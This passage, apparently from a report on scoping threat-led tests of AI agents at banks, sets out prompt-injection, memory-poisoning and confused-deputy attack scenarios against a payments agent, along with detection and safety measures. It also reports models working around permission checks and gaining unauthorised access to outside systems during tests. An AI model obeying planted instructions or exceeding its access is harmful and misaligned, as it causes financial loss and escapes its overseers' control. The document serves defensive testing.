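| Nx | Developers generally | Not when firms reported it | Yes | No, malware gave the instructions |

No case in this table has a yes in every column, the kind of case a threat intelligence provider would want. The Copilot case comes closest to the invoice agent because the attack needed only one email from a stranger, but researchers sent that email. In the cases with real losses, the attackers had already gained access by other means.

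The gap has at least two possible explanations. Criminals may not bother with agents while easier routes remain open, or they may have succeeded without anyone finding out. A misdirected payment looks like ordinary invoice fraud unless somebody checks what the agent had read. Financial firms in the EU must report major technology incidents to their authorities under DORA, so supervisors may know of cases that the public doesn't. A generic threat landscape would be a sensible way to share what they know without naming the victims.

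### AI as the attacker's instrument

Most of the recent reports of "AI attacks" on financial firms are about criminals using AI, but readers can easily mistake them for evidence about the firms' own AI agents.

The clearest example is the hacking of South Korean financial firms in late September and early October 2026. CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed AI tool for penetration testing, with language models including Anthropic's Claude (Coker, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, 2026). Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, told Moon that the attacker was fairly unskilled, and answered "All of it" when asked what the AI had made possible (*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak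 security opened the door*, 2026).

The AI found flaws in websites and exploited them with SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. At several firms, the attacker got in through supporting systems that employees or loan brokers used. The attacks did not depend on the banks having any AI, and nothing in Meyers's account suggests that the attacker tried to manipulate an agent.

Korean regulators confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the personal data of roughly 100,000 people, but that total should not be attributed to this attacker alone. CrowdStrike says the attacker may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China, but cannot confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*).

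Incident databases can also blur the distinction between attacks that use AI and attacks on AI agents. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, puts the year's cryptocurrency thefts at over $600 million by April. It describes North Korean groups using AI for deepfakes, social engineering and automated scanning for flaws. The monitor counts this as an AI incident because the use of AI led to financial harm. That is reasonable for its purposes, but a provider would be wrong to cite the number of such incidents as evidence of attacks on agents.

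The Korean case helps indirectly. It shows that an inexperienced person with AI tools could break into financial firms, so a bank no longer has to treat an AI-equipped attacker as hypothetical. It also supports the idea that criminals haven't needed to attack agents, since a well-known flaw in a brokers' website was enough.

### Catalogues of techniques

Providers can use two public catalogues to describe an attack on an agent. One is ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving each aim. The techniques include direct and indirect prompt injection, and MITRE has added some that are specific to agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory or stealing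 data through a tool the agent is allowed to use.

The other catalogue is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025 by OWASP, a volunteer-led foundation for software security. The list begins with agent goal hijacking, then tool misuse, then identity and privilege abuse. Lower entries include cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents, which would cover a clerk who approves a payment based on the agent's summary.

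These catalogues give testers, defenders and the authority the shared terms they need to describe what happened. With ATLAS, a provider can write out the invoice attack as a sequence of steps: learning which product the bank uses, planting an instruction in a document, and having the agent call its payment tool. The defenders can later record which steps they detected. OWASP's list is better suited to checking whether a set of scenarios has missed a kind of failure.

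Neither catalogue provides the kind of threat intelligence that the TLPT standards require. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, profiles named groups and the techniques each has used, so a provider can base a scenario on how a particular group operates. ATLAS has case studies, many of them researchers' demonstrations, but no comparable profiles. OWASP's ranking reflects expert judgement about risk, so goal hijacking, which it ranks first, is not necessarily the most common attack. Both catalogues are also written for a general audience, so they can't be used to establish whether anyone intends to attack a particular bank.

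### The forward-looking scenario

Article 10(4) of the TLPT standards lets a bank make one scenario "non-threat-led", so that testers imitate a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat" instead of a known attacker. That threat must have high predictive or similar value, given how the threats to that bank are likely to develop.

The forward-looking scenario looks like the natural place for an attack on an agent. The technique works in experiments, and firms are giving agents more authority. The only thing missing is an example of a criminal using the technique on a bank. A provider can explain this without exaggerating the evidence to meet the usual standard. Since an attacker with AI tools is now a documented threat, a bank can include one in an ordinary scenario and keep the forward-looking one for attacks on its agents.

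However, a test programme that relied on this clause would not test agents much. A bank that ran the minimum of three scenarios one after another, with equal time for each, would spend four of the twelve weeks on the forward-looking one, or about 2.6% of a three-year cycle. The clause also allows only one such scenario however many the bank runs, so a coding agent and a fraud-review agent would have to share it or be tested in separate cycles.

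The scenario is also optional. A bank can meet the requirement with three fully threat-led scenarios, or use the exception for something else, such as an attack with a future quantum computer. The authority can withhold approval if the intelligence report would not lead to an effective test, but it would struggle to argue that a test is ineffective merely because the bank declined an option. Even if the bank does include its agents, officially labelling the threat fictional may weaken the result, because a board can then more easily postpone an expensive fix.

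It is probably better to use the exception only where it is needed. Criminals have sent companies forged invoices and false notices of changed bank details for years, and the FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in reported losses from these frauds in 2024. Their motive and methods are known, and they already write to accounts departments. If an agent now reads that mail, a scenario can keep the criminals and the forged invoice and change only the recipient. The Binance theft likewise supports a threat-led scenario for internal coding agents.

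A strict test manager could reply that hidden instructions are a new method, so the scenario is effectively forward-looking. The standards do not specify how much novelty an ordinary scenario can contain. But real attackers adapt to what they find, and the ECB expects testers to look for another route when one is blocked. It would be odd if testers could forge an invoice to deceive a clerk but needed a special exception to add a hidden instruction for the software that had replaced the clerk. The exception could then be reserved for attacks with no close precedent, such as steering a credit agent's research so that it recommends a bad loan.

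### When there is no attacker

An agent sometimes takes an unauthorised action even when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic found that, in rare cases, its own model worked around a broken permission check to finish a task. Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can create vulnerabilities by pursuing its goal in an unexpected way, and that these can be hard to spot at the time. For example, an agent might open a folder of client files to everyone in the bank because a colleague's request kept failing.

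*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American supervisors have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Some of its sources feared that rogue agents could undermine financial stability.

A threat-led test may not be able to cover such a failure. DORA defines a TLPT as one that mimics the methods of "real-life threat actors perceived as posing a genuine cyber threat". When an agent misbehaves by itself, there is no attacker whose methods the testers could copy. But DORA takes its definition of a cyber threat from the EU's Cybersecurity Act, where the term includes any circumstance or event that could harm information systems or their users, and a malfunctioning agent clearly meets that definition.

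A bank might therefore propose the malfunction as its one non-threat-led scenario. But the TLPT standards supplement DORA and cannot widen its definition of the test, so a cautious authority would probably ask that the scenario include at least a hypothetical attacker.

The most promising candidate is a malicious insider. Like a dishonest employee, an agent has a valid login, knows the internal systems and can do damage without breaking in. Many controls against dishonest employees, such as spending limits, second approvals and alerts for unusual behaviour, work whatever the motive. Testers could take over the refund agent's credentials and issue eight refunds of £500 to see whether anyone at the bank noticed. The defenders' first decisions would be much the same in a real malfunction, because they couldn't tell from an alert about strange refunds whether the cause was a thief, a planted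 instruction or the model itself.

An agent's mistakes differ from an insider's fraud in their cause. An insider wants something, plans for it and usually tries to avoid being caught, and intelligence about past fraudsters helps testers imitate that. An agent's mistake may serve no recognisable purpose. Testers who act out a careful theft might miss the more likely problem, such as an agent that makes the same small error in thousands of accounts in an hour. They could script that error instead, but the test would then be a resilience exercise with no adversary.

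An insider scenario also cannot show how often an agent would misbehave. Suppose that one task in 10,000 goes wrong without an attacker and that the agent completes 5,000 tasks during the twelve weeks. The expected number of failures is 0.5, so the testers would probably see none. Measuring the rate requires long-term monitoring or many trials on a copy of the agent. A threat-led test can cover what happens after the agent goes wrong, if someone plays the attacker.

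A malfunction in somebody else's agent could still belong in an ordinary threat-led test. Anand and colleagues mention that rogue agents developed by OpenAI were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The word "rogue" suggests that no person ordered the intrusion, but Hugging Face still had to deal with an intruder. If the same happened to a bank, its defenders would face an outside intruder whose methods testers could study and copy, even though no human had chosen the bank as a target.

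## How would a test of an AI agent be scoped?

A bank can scope a test of an AI agent much as it scopes any other threat-led test. It starts with a function, identifies the systems behind it, and then sets a flag for each system. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) sets out this order, and the Dutch central bank (DNB) follows it in its template, the *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026). Neither document has a field for AI agents, so the bank has to add what each agent reads, which tools it can use, what it stores in memory and who approves its actions.

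In this hypothetical example, a mid-sized bank counts as systemically important in its own country, so its authority has told it to run a test. The bank's payments agent reads suppliers' emails and invoices, checks them against purchase orders and supplier records, and prepares payments. Payments below €2,000 go out automatically, and a clerk approves the rest.

### From the function to its agents

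The bank first chooses a critical or important function. The payments agent pays the bank's own suppliers, which probably isn't such a function, but it sends its orders to the same payment system that moves customers' money. The bank therefore chooses customer payments and lists the payment system as a supporting system. It also lists the agent, because the agent can create and release orders in that system.

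If the agent used a separate system, the bank could still choose to include supplier payments in the test. The ECB lets a bank include non-critical functions, in consultation with the test manager, as long as they don't interfere with testing critical ones.

The control team can find the agents by checking which accounts with write access to the payment system belong to software that uses a language model. Asking heads of department would be less reliable, since they may not know that a supplier has added an agent to an existing product in a routine update. It would also risk revealing the test to more people. Under CBEST, the control team usually includes only one expert for each tested system, according to the Bank of England. For an agent, that expert needs to know both its instructions and its permissions, which two different teams may have set.

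In the example, the search finds a second agent, the records agent, which keeps suppliers' details up to date and takes requests from staff and the payments agent.

| | Payments agent | Records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Emails, invoices, purchase orders, supplier records, its own notes | Requests from staff and from the payments agent, supplier records |
| Can do alone | Release payments below €2,000, reply to suppliers, save notes | Edit any field of a supplier record except bank details |
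| Memory | Notes on each supplier, kept for a year | None between requests |
| Needs a clerk for | Payments of €2,000 or more | Changes to bank details |

Much of this information may already exist. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper by security specialists from large European banks and insurers, recommends that firms keep an inventory of each agent's models, tools, plugins and memory stores, and record whether a person approves each action, only watches, or plays no part. The recommendations are not binding, and a control team that finds no such inventory will have to build one quietly.

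### Where outsiders can place text

The control team next marks every place where text from an outsider can reach an agent. For the payments agent, the obvious places are the body of an email and the attached invoice. File names also count, as does the free-text box where a new supplier describes its business, because the bank copies that description into the supplier record.

Marking text by who wrote it is safer than marking it by where the bank stores it. The supplier record looks like an internal source, but parts of it came from outside. The same applies to requests between agents, since the records agent never opens a stranger's email but acts on requests from an agent that does. The EFR also includes the output of an agent's tools among the places where an attacker can hide instructions.

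The marks can also show how hard each place is to reach. Anyone can email an invoice, but only an approved supplier can get text into a supplier record, and only an employee can comment on a purchase order. These differences later determine which attacker suits which scenario and what help the testers may need.

### Flags that describe a business outcome

The ECB requires each flag to state what must happen for the testers to have reached it. In its worked example on interbank payments, the testers have to demonstrate the theft of funds. The equivalent for the payments agent would be that the payment system releases a payment to an account that isn't on the supplier's record, on the agent's order and without a person's approval. Showing only that the agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice would not be definite enough.

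A released payment is a better measure of a successful attack than odd output from the model, because odd output may do no harm. A hijacked agent might tell a supplier that it has paid an invoice when the payment system has refused the order. Conversely, an agent can send €1,900 to a thief and write an ordinary summary. Somebody also has to judge whether output is odd, and language models that researchers used as judges have disagreed widely about the same runs. A released payment appears in the payment system's records, so there is little room for dispute.

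An outcome is also easier to explain to the people who pay for repairs. DNB wants a scope document that senior managers can follow, and a director can see what is wrong with a payment to a stranger without understanding prompt injection.

The flag should also include what the bank intended. "Eight payments for work that nobody ordered" describes a loss, which would be missed if the flag were only "eight payments below the limit", because those payments are permitted. The Dubai Financial Services Authority draws this distinction between permitted actions and intended outcomes.

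Flags of this kind hide near misses. If the agent obeys every planted instruction but a single check in the payment system stops each payment, the testers miss their flag, and the bank could conclude that its agent is sound. The test plan should therefore list milestones toward the flag: the agent opened the document, changed its next step, called the payment tool, and had the call accepted. The testers can't observe most of these from outside, so someone on the control team has to look them up in the logs without attracting attention. The results can go into the testers' report, alongside the other techniques that worked or failed.

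The bank also has to assign each flag to a security property. The standards list four, but the ECB and DNB forms leave out authenticity. A forged request that passes for a supplier's own would fit authenticity best, but on those forms the bank would have to enter it under integrity.

### Three scenarios for the payments agent

**The forged invoice** uses prompt injection. The attackers are criminals who already send companies false invoices. They email an invoice in the name of a known supplier, with a real order number, a plausible amount of €1,850 and text that directs the agent to pay the attackers' account. The agent reads the invoice, finds the matching order and calls the payment tool with that account number. No clerk sees the payment because it is below €2,000.

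In **the patient supplier** scenario, the attackers hijack the agent's goal over several steps. They run a small company that has become an approved supplier. For six weeks they send honest invoices and friendly emails, written so that the agent records in its notes that the supplier's work needs no purchase order and that the supplier bills large jobs in parts. The agent reads these notes each time it deals with the supplier, and its task gradually shifts from checking whether the bank owes the money to getting the invoices paid. The attackers then send eight invoices of €1,900 each, €15,200 in total, for work that nobody ordered.

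In the **borrowed permission** scenario, an intruder uses one agent to make another take an unauthorised action. The intruder has stolen a purchasing employee's login, which can't change payment limits but can add comments to purchase orders. The payments agent reads those comments, and a planted one causes it to send the records agent a request to raise one supplier's automatic limit from €2,000 to €50,000. The records agent treats the request as internal and makes the change. It can do this because the bank gave it permission to edit almost every field, though it was meant to update addresses and telephone numbers. Security engineers call a program in the records agent's position a confused deputy, because someone with little authority has used its greater authority.

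| | Forged invoice | Patient supplier | Borrowed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Email attachment | Months of ordinary correspondence, shortened to six weeks | Comment on a purchase order |
| Flag | Payment released to an account not on the supplier's record | Eight payments released for work nobody ordered | Limit raised without a person's approval |
| Leg-up | A supplier created for the test, with an open order | A description of what the agent saves in its notes | An ordinary purchasing login |
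| Control under test | Payment system's comparison of the account with the record | Rules on what may enter the notes, and a cap on each supplier's weekly total | Limits on the records agent's permissions, and a second approval |
| What defenders should see | An account number that appears in the invoice but not in the record | A note that came from a supplier's email and relaxes a check | A limit change by an agent with no employee's request behind it |

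Every control in the table either works outside the model or governs what the model is allowed to keep. The Monetary Authority of Singapore takes a similar approach in an industry paper that proposes controls at the point where a financial agent acts, according to A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control*. The EFR also advises firms to check a payment's amount and beneficiary with fixed rules rather than rely on the model's own reasoning.

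The three scenarios would not be a complete threat-led test under the EU rules, because they all attack integrity and none disrupts a service or exposes confidential information. The bank could add secondary flags, such as getting the agent to email one supplier's contract to another supplier. But it would more likely combine one or two of the agent scenarios with conventional attacks.

There is also a practical reason to do so. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires scenarios to be independent, but these three depend on the same agent. If a defender noticed the forged invoice in week two and switched the agent off, the scenario in which a patient supplier writes to the agent could not continue.

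Some scenarios have more evidence behind them than others, as the state of threat intelligence would suggest. The forged invoice has some basis in real invoice fraud, and the borrowed permission in the Binance theft. The patient supplier has no close precedent and would probably have to be the one forward-looking scenario that the standards allow. If a bank hasn't included a forward-looking scenario by the time the attack starts, the ECB allows one scenario to become forward-looking during the attack, provided the test manager, the control team and the testers agree. Testers who came across an unlisted agent in week five could use this option.

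### Agreeing limits and leg-ups

The testers write the scenarios in their test plan from the attacker's point of view. The ECB expects each scenario to describe the attacker's motive, route and techniques, as well as the flags, the leg-ups and the measures for controlling risk. It also wants testers to use the terms in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to describe the techniques, so they would have to borrow terms from ATLAS for steps that involve planted text.

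In a conventional attack, the testers take weeks to get in and move through the bank's systems, and they can call the control team before the last step. An attack using the forged invoice may go through every stage within a minute of the agent opening the email. The testers can't pause it before it reaches the flag, so the control team has to approve each document before the testers send it. The limits on amounts and payees must also be in place by then.

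The agent can reply to suppliers, so if it were hijacked it might email a real company that has nothing to do with the test. The standards forbid testers to bring in out-of-scope systems without authorisation, and such an email could do that. The plan should therefore restrict the test to suppliers created for it. The ECB also advises testers to plan around periods such as the preparation of quarterly accounts, when an accounts department has the least time to deal with any problems.

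Before the attack starts, the testers give the control team and the test managers a list of the domain names, email addresses and file fingerprints they expect to use. The list is especially important in this test because criminals regularly send the bank false invoices. Without it, the control team might mistake a real fraud for part of the test and let it proceed.

For each leg-up, the plan specifies what the help is, who grants it, by what date and through which procedure. For example, if the testers haven't stolen a purchasing login by the end of week three, the leader of the control team might give them one. For insider scenarios, the Bank of England suggests agreeing on the account's privilege level in advance and using real user profiles and devices so that the account doesn't stand out.

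A leg-up should not skip the step that the scenario is meant to test. Placing a false note directly in the agent's memory would save six weeks, but the test would not show whether an outsider could get one in. Switching off the email filter would create the same problem, and the ECB already bans disabling security controls. Telling the testers what the agent tends to remember is more defensible, since a patient attacker could work this out from its replies. The ECB applies much the same standard to information it lets banks share, which an advanced attacker with more time and fewer scruples should be able to obtain.

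### Detecting an attack when every action looks permitted

Security staff usually look for signs of a break-in, such as a login from an unusual place or a program that nobody installed. An agent that an attacker has hijacked leaves few of these signs. It uses its own account, its own tools and amounts within its limits. The patient supplier might leave a trail like this:

| Step | What the log shows | What gives it away |
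|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a note | A permitted change to its memory | The note came from the supplier's own email and relaxes a check |
| The agent accepts an invoice | "Order check complete" | No purchase order exists |
| The agent releases a payment | €1,900, below the limit | It is the eighth that week to the same small supplier |

No entry in the middle column would trigger an alert by itself. The defenders have to compare the agent's actions with what it had read and what the bank had ordered, and they need the right logs to do so. The EFR recommends recording every tool call with its parameters and result, linking it to the agent and to the user or session, and storing the record so that tampering can be detected. It also recommends tagging each entry in an agent's memory with its source. With these records, an analyst could trace a payment back to the email that prompted it.

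The agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence, because hijacked agents often conceal what they have done. The control team should also check at the scoping stage whether the agent can edit or delete its logs. One of the EFR's examples is an invoice with hidden instructions to do this.

Existing scoring forms don't fit this kind of attack well. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Assessment Guide* (2024), an optional part of the UK's scheme for smaller firms, has testers record when the firm detected each intrusion into its network and whether it did so through a security process, through a side effect such as unusual use of computing resources, or only because the testers told it. The testers also record the cause the firm identified, when and how it contained the attack, and how many critical and non-critical systems they compromised. The patient supplier never enters the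 network, so a tester who filled in the form literally could report no intrusions and no compromised systems even though the bank had lost €15,200.

The questions about time, method and containment would still work if testers asked them about outcomes. For each step, they could give one of four grades:

1. Someone noticed and acted before the outcome occurred.
2. Someone noticed afterwards, but in time to recover the money or reverse the change.
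3. Nobody noticed, but the defenders could reconstruct the step from their logs during the replay.
4. The logs did not allow anyone to explain what had happened.

Recording the last two grades separately is useful because a bank that already has good logs can add alerts with less work than a bank that lacks them. In an EU test, the defenders' report lists log entries only for the steps they detected, so the replay would have to add the entries they had but overlooked.

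A control that blocks an attack should count as prevention, which is scored separately from detection. If the payment system rejects the attackers' account fifty times and nobody looks at the rejections, the attackers can keep trying until they find a gap. An alert should count as detection only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the bank handles 1,000 invoices a week and a new rule wrongly flags 1% of them. Over twelve weeks, the rule produces 120 false alerts. If it also catches all eight of the patient supplier's invoices, only 8 of the 128 alerts, or one in 16, are real. Analysts who clear each alert in a few seconds may well clear the real ones too.

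The person who notices a simulated attack may not work in security. A clerk might wonder about an unfamiliar supplier, or an engineer who maintains the agent might find a strange note. Their reactions would count only if they didn't know about the test, but the usual list of defenders' tasks in the standards covers security monitoring, infrastructure, the helpdesk and incident management. The control team should decide during scoping who else counts as a defender.

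Containment also works differently for an agent. Isolating an infected computer usually stops an intruder from using it, but restarting the payments agent would leave the false note in its memory, and the supplier's next invoice would still go through. To contain the attack, the defenders have to pause the agent, remove the note and review the payments made since it appeared. The testers must also remove the note at the end of the test, because the standards require them to remove backdoors and malware, and a planted note is the nearest equivalent in an agent.

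### What to leave out of the scope

Two of the six security risks of agents that the EFR lists fit badly in a threat-led test. One is that agents at several firms might react to the same news and sell simultaneously, which testers at a single bank can't reproduce. The other is that an agent might reinforce a bias by learning from its own past decisions. Testers could imitate an attacker who poisons the agent's memory, but a bias that grows without an attacker calls for long-term monitoring.

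The bank can usually leave out agents that only read public information and have no route to the function in scope. It can also leave out the model supplier's servers, which nobody may attack without the supplier's consent. For attacks that would stop a service or destroy data, the Bank of England accepts that testers may stop once they are in a position to do the damage, though it warns that this has less impact than a full test.

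The scope should include the email filter, the payee check and the clerk, even though none of them is part of the agent, because they determine whether a hijacked agent costs the bank anything. Testing the model alone would leave out most of the controls in the scenarios.

A bank might also be tempted to leave out an agent because it is weak, and the EU's paperwork might not reveal this until late. The scope document must give reasons for leaving out a function but not a system. The standards require reasons about systems only in the summary report, after the attack is over. Under CBEST, by contrast, the firm gives its reasons for the proposed systems during scoping. A European test manager could catch such omissions earlier by asking during scoping for a full list of the agents that can write to each system in scope, with a reason for each one the bank wants to omit.

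### Alone or inside a full attack?

Testers could attack an isolated copy of the payments agent with no defenders watching, or attack the agent as part of a test of the whole bank. Like any penetration test of a single system, an attack on a copy leaves out the bank's staff and its other defences. This is a serious gap because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what surrounds the model. A copy may also lack the live agent's notes and the untidy supplier records it works from.

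The case for testing the agent alone is that a full attack may reveal very little about it. The chance that a planted invoice leads to a loss can be broken into three parts:

chance of loss = chance the agent obeys × chance the controls let the payment through × chance nobody stops it in time

Suppose the agent obeys one planted invoice in 20, the controls miss one bad payment in five, and the defenders miss half of what gets past the controls. The chance that a planted invoice causes a loss is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200. If the testers send ten invoices during a covert test, the bank has about a 95% chance of losing nothing. The bank could not tell from that result whether its model, its payee check or its staff had protected it. Hundreds of trials on a copy of the agent would give a good estimate of how often it obeys planted invoices, but not of how often the controls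 or the defenders miss bad payments.

It therefore makes sense to test a copy of the agent first and carry the few attacks that work into the covert test. The testers would not spend their twelve weeks finding out which documents the agent ignores, and the defenders would face attacks with a real chance of success. The ECB lets banks add test and pre-production systems to the scope, so one scope document could cover both stages.

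Giving the testers a copy of the bank's agent might exaggerate what an outsider could do, because criminals don't have one. But criminals can practise on public models, and attacks that work on one model often work on others. A reasonable compromise is for the testers to build an imitation from a public model and whatever the threat intelligence provider has found out about the agent. If they still need the bank's copy, they can record it as a leg-up.

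Not every agent needs both stages. If a fixed rule in the payment system is the only safeguard against a loss, testers can try to break that rule on a copy in an afternoon, and a covert attack would add little. The covert stage is worthwhile where the bank relies on people to notice something wrong, as it does with the patient supplier's eight small invoices.

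## Can a live agent be tested safely, and how many attempts are enough?

When testers send false invoices to a live payments agent, the agent may pay them with real money. A bank can keep that risk acceptable by controlling where the money goes and what the agent remembers afterwards. Making enough attempts to get a meaningful result is harder. An agent that ignores a planted instruction today may follow it tomorrow, but if testers try hundreds of times on a live system, the defenders will probably notice.

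### What the risk rules mean for an agent

Under Article 5 of the European Commission's TLPT standards, the control team must consider risks including corrupted data, harm to third parties and incomplete restoration of systems after the test. The team's leader can suspend a test under Article 11 if it threatens serious disruption, including to the bank's counterparties. For an agent, the most important rule is probably Article 7's ban on "uncontrolled modification" of data and systems.

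The ban covers only uncontrolled changes, so a bank may let an agent make a false payment if the bank has decided beforehand where the money can go and how to get it back.

A test's effects on an agent's memory are harder to control than its effects on money. Testers know what their own malware will write to a system, but when they email an agent, they don't know what it will record. After a friendly message from a test supplier, the agent might note that this supplier's small jobs need no purchase order. If the note leaves out the supplier's name, the agent might start paying real suppliers for work that nobody requested.

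A hijacked agent can also pass the instruction on to other agents. If the payments agent gets the records agent to raise a supplier's automatic limit to €50,000, real criminals can use the higher limit until someone lowers it. Every other agent that reads the record will treat the new limit as genuine.

The clean-up duties in Article 7 fit malware better than planted text. Testers must use "scope and date kill switches", which stop a tool from working outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date. Testers could add "until 30 June" to a planted sentence, but the model might still follow the sentence after that date. The cut-off therefore has to be in ordinary software, such as a rule in the payment system that rejects the test's accounts from 1 July.

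Article 7 also requires a procedure for backups that may contain tools from the test. Backups of an agent's notes need the same procedure, because if the bank restores the week-six backup a year later, it will also restore the planted note.

### Safeguards and what they cost in realism

The standards don't prescribe safeguards for AI agents, so a bank would have to design its own. The most useful safeguard is probably a marked account, which the control team owns and the payment system recognises as part of the test. The testers put its number on a forged invoice, so any money the agent sends stays under the bank's control. Holding the account at another bank makes the test more realistic, because the payment then has to pass the checks on outgoing transfers.

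The mark should be visible only to the payment system and the control team. If the supplier's record says "Test Supplier 1", a clerk or the model may detect the test. But if the account is well disguised, staff may mistake the payment for a crime and call the police. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) recommends halting the test immediately if the defenders have involved outside bodies and the control team can't stop the escalation.

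A value cap limits the total loss. A low cap on each payment would spoil the test, because a clerk who would question €1,850 may not question €5. A cap on the whole scenario keeps the test more realistic. For a planned attack with eight invoices of €1,900, the bank can set the cap at €15,200, which allows all eight payments but blocks a ninth. A cap on payments to test suppliers won't stop the agent from paying a real supplier by mistake, so someone on the control team should also compare the agent's payments with purchase orders every day.

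Where possible, the flags should depend on actions that the bank can reverse. It can take money back from its own account and lower a limit again, but it can't unsend an email. For flags about confidentiality, the testers can plant invented client files for the agent to leak. Holding each test payment for an hour before releasing it would be safer, but the test would no longer show whether staff could recover a payment that had already left.

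The stop control has to act faster than a person can. The control team leader may be asleep when the agent opens an invoice at 3 a.m., so an automatic rule should pause the agent if, for example, it pays a new, unmarked account. The rule should cut off the agent's tools, because a hijacked model may not stop when told to. It also has to cover payments the agent has ordered but the payment system has not yet released.

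A stop control doesn't make the test less realistic until it stops the agent. After that, real suppliers wait for payment, clerks have to take over, and colleagues will ask why the agent is off. The ECB allows a cover story, such as a local penetration test, when defenders detect something, and the same story might work here.

A memory snapshot is a copy of the agent's notes from before the test. Restoring the whole snapshot afterwards would be simple but would delete twelve weeks of genuine notes. It is better to compare the old notes with the new ones and remove those that came from the test, including any general rules the agent drew from advice about one supplier. Restoring the snapshot during the test would make slow attacks impossible, because they need a false note to last for weeks.

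### A copy is safe only if it is sealed

Testers can avoid most of these problems by attacking a copy of the agent that uses fake money and suppliers. But the copy can still do real damage if it has a working connection to outside systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic identified three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of earlier runs. It found the fourth in August, among records that the first search had missed.

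In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

Those models were told to hack something and ran without their usual cyber safeguards. A copy of an invoice agent is much less likely to break into a stranger's server, but a more ordinary mistake could still cause trouble. For instance, the copy might keep the live password for the mail server and write to a real supplier. The copy needs its own passwords that work nowhere else, and testers should confirm from inside it that they can't reach outside systems.

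| | Live agent | Sealed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Practical number of tries | Perhaps a few dozen | Hundreds or thousands |
| Money and data | Real, within the safeguards | Invented |
| After each try | The agent's memory carries over | The testers can reset everything |
| What the bank learns | Whether an attack gets past the whole bank | How often the agent obeys |
| Main danger | Harm to customers or suppliers | A forgotten connection to a live system |

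### How many tries are enough

Because a model's output is partly random, one failed attack proves little. Suppose that an attack works with probability p each time and that no try affects another. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 2% chance of working on each attempt, testers who try it 100 times have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of seeing it work at least once. A tester who tried only once would have a 98% chance of missing the weakness. This is one reason *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also counts a test case as a success for the attacker if any of N attempts works.

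By the same reasoning, p may be above zero even if all n attempts fail. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failed attempts in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success if p = 2% | Upper bound on p if every try fails |
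|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% |

A bank whose live agent has resisted ten false invoices can't rule out that one in four such invoices would work. Rarer failures take far more attempts to find. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, testers would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing even one success, which in practice means testing a copy of the agent instead of the live one.

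### Attackers who learn from failure

Real results don't follow the formula closely. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

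The most likely reason for the gap is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose each attempt succeeds 4% of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is 2%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task have only a 49% chance of succeeding at least once, because more attempts don't help on the hard half. In such a case, the formula overestimates the chance that an attack will succeed.

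It is too optimistic against an attacker who adapts. If the agent replies that an invoice has no matching order, the attacker can add an order number to the next one. Each failure therefore raises p, the chance that the next attempt works. VentureBeat describes test campaigns by Anthropic in which an attacking model has 200 attempts and changes its approach after each failure.

This problem affects the upper bound more than the first formula. If one malicious invoice fails three hundred times, the bank can put a limit on how often that invoice works, but it learns very little about the next one an attacker will write. *AutoPI* (2026) makes the same objection to benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks.

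An attacker can change the goal as well as the wording. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that searching for better ways to reach one goal doesn't show that an agent resists attacks with other goals, and focuses on goals close to the user's own task. A payments agent might never pay a stranger's account but still pay the right supplier twice, or answer an honest question and add another client's details to the reply.

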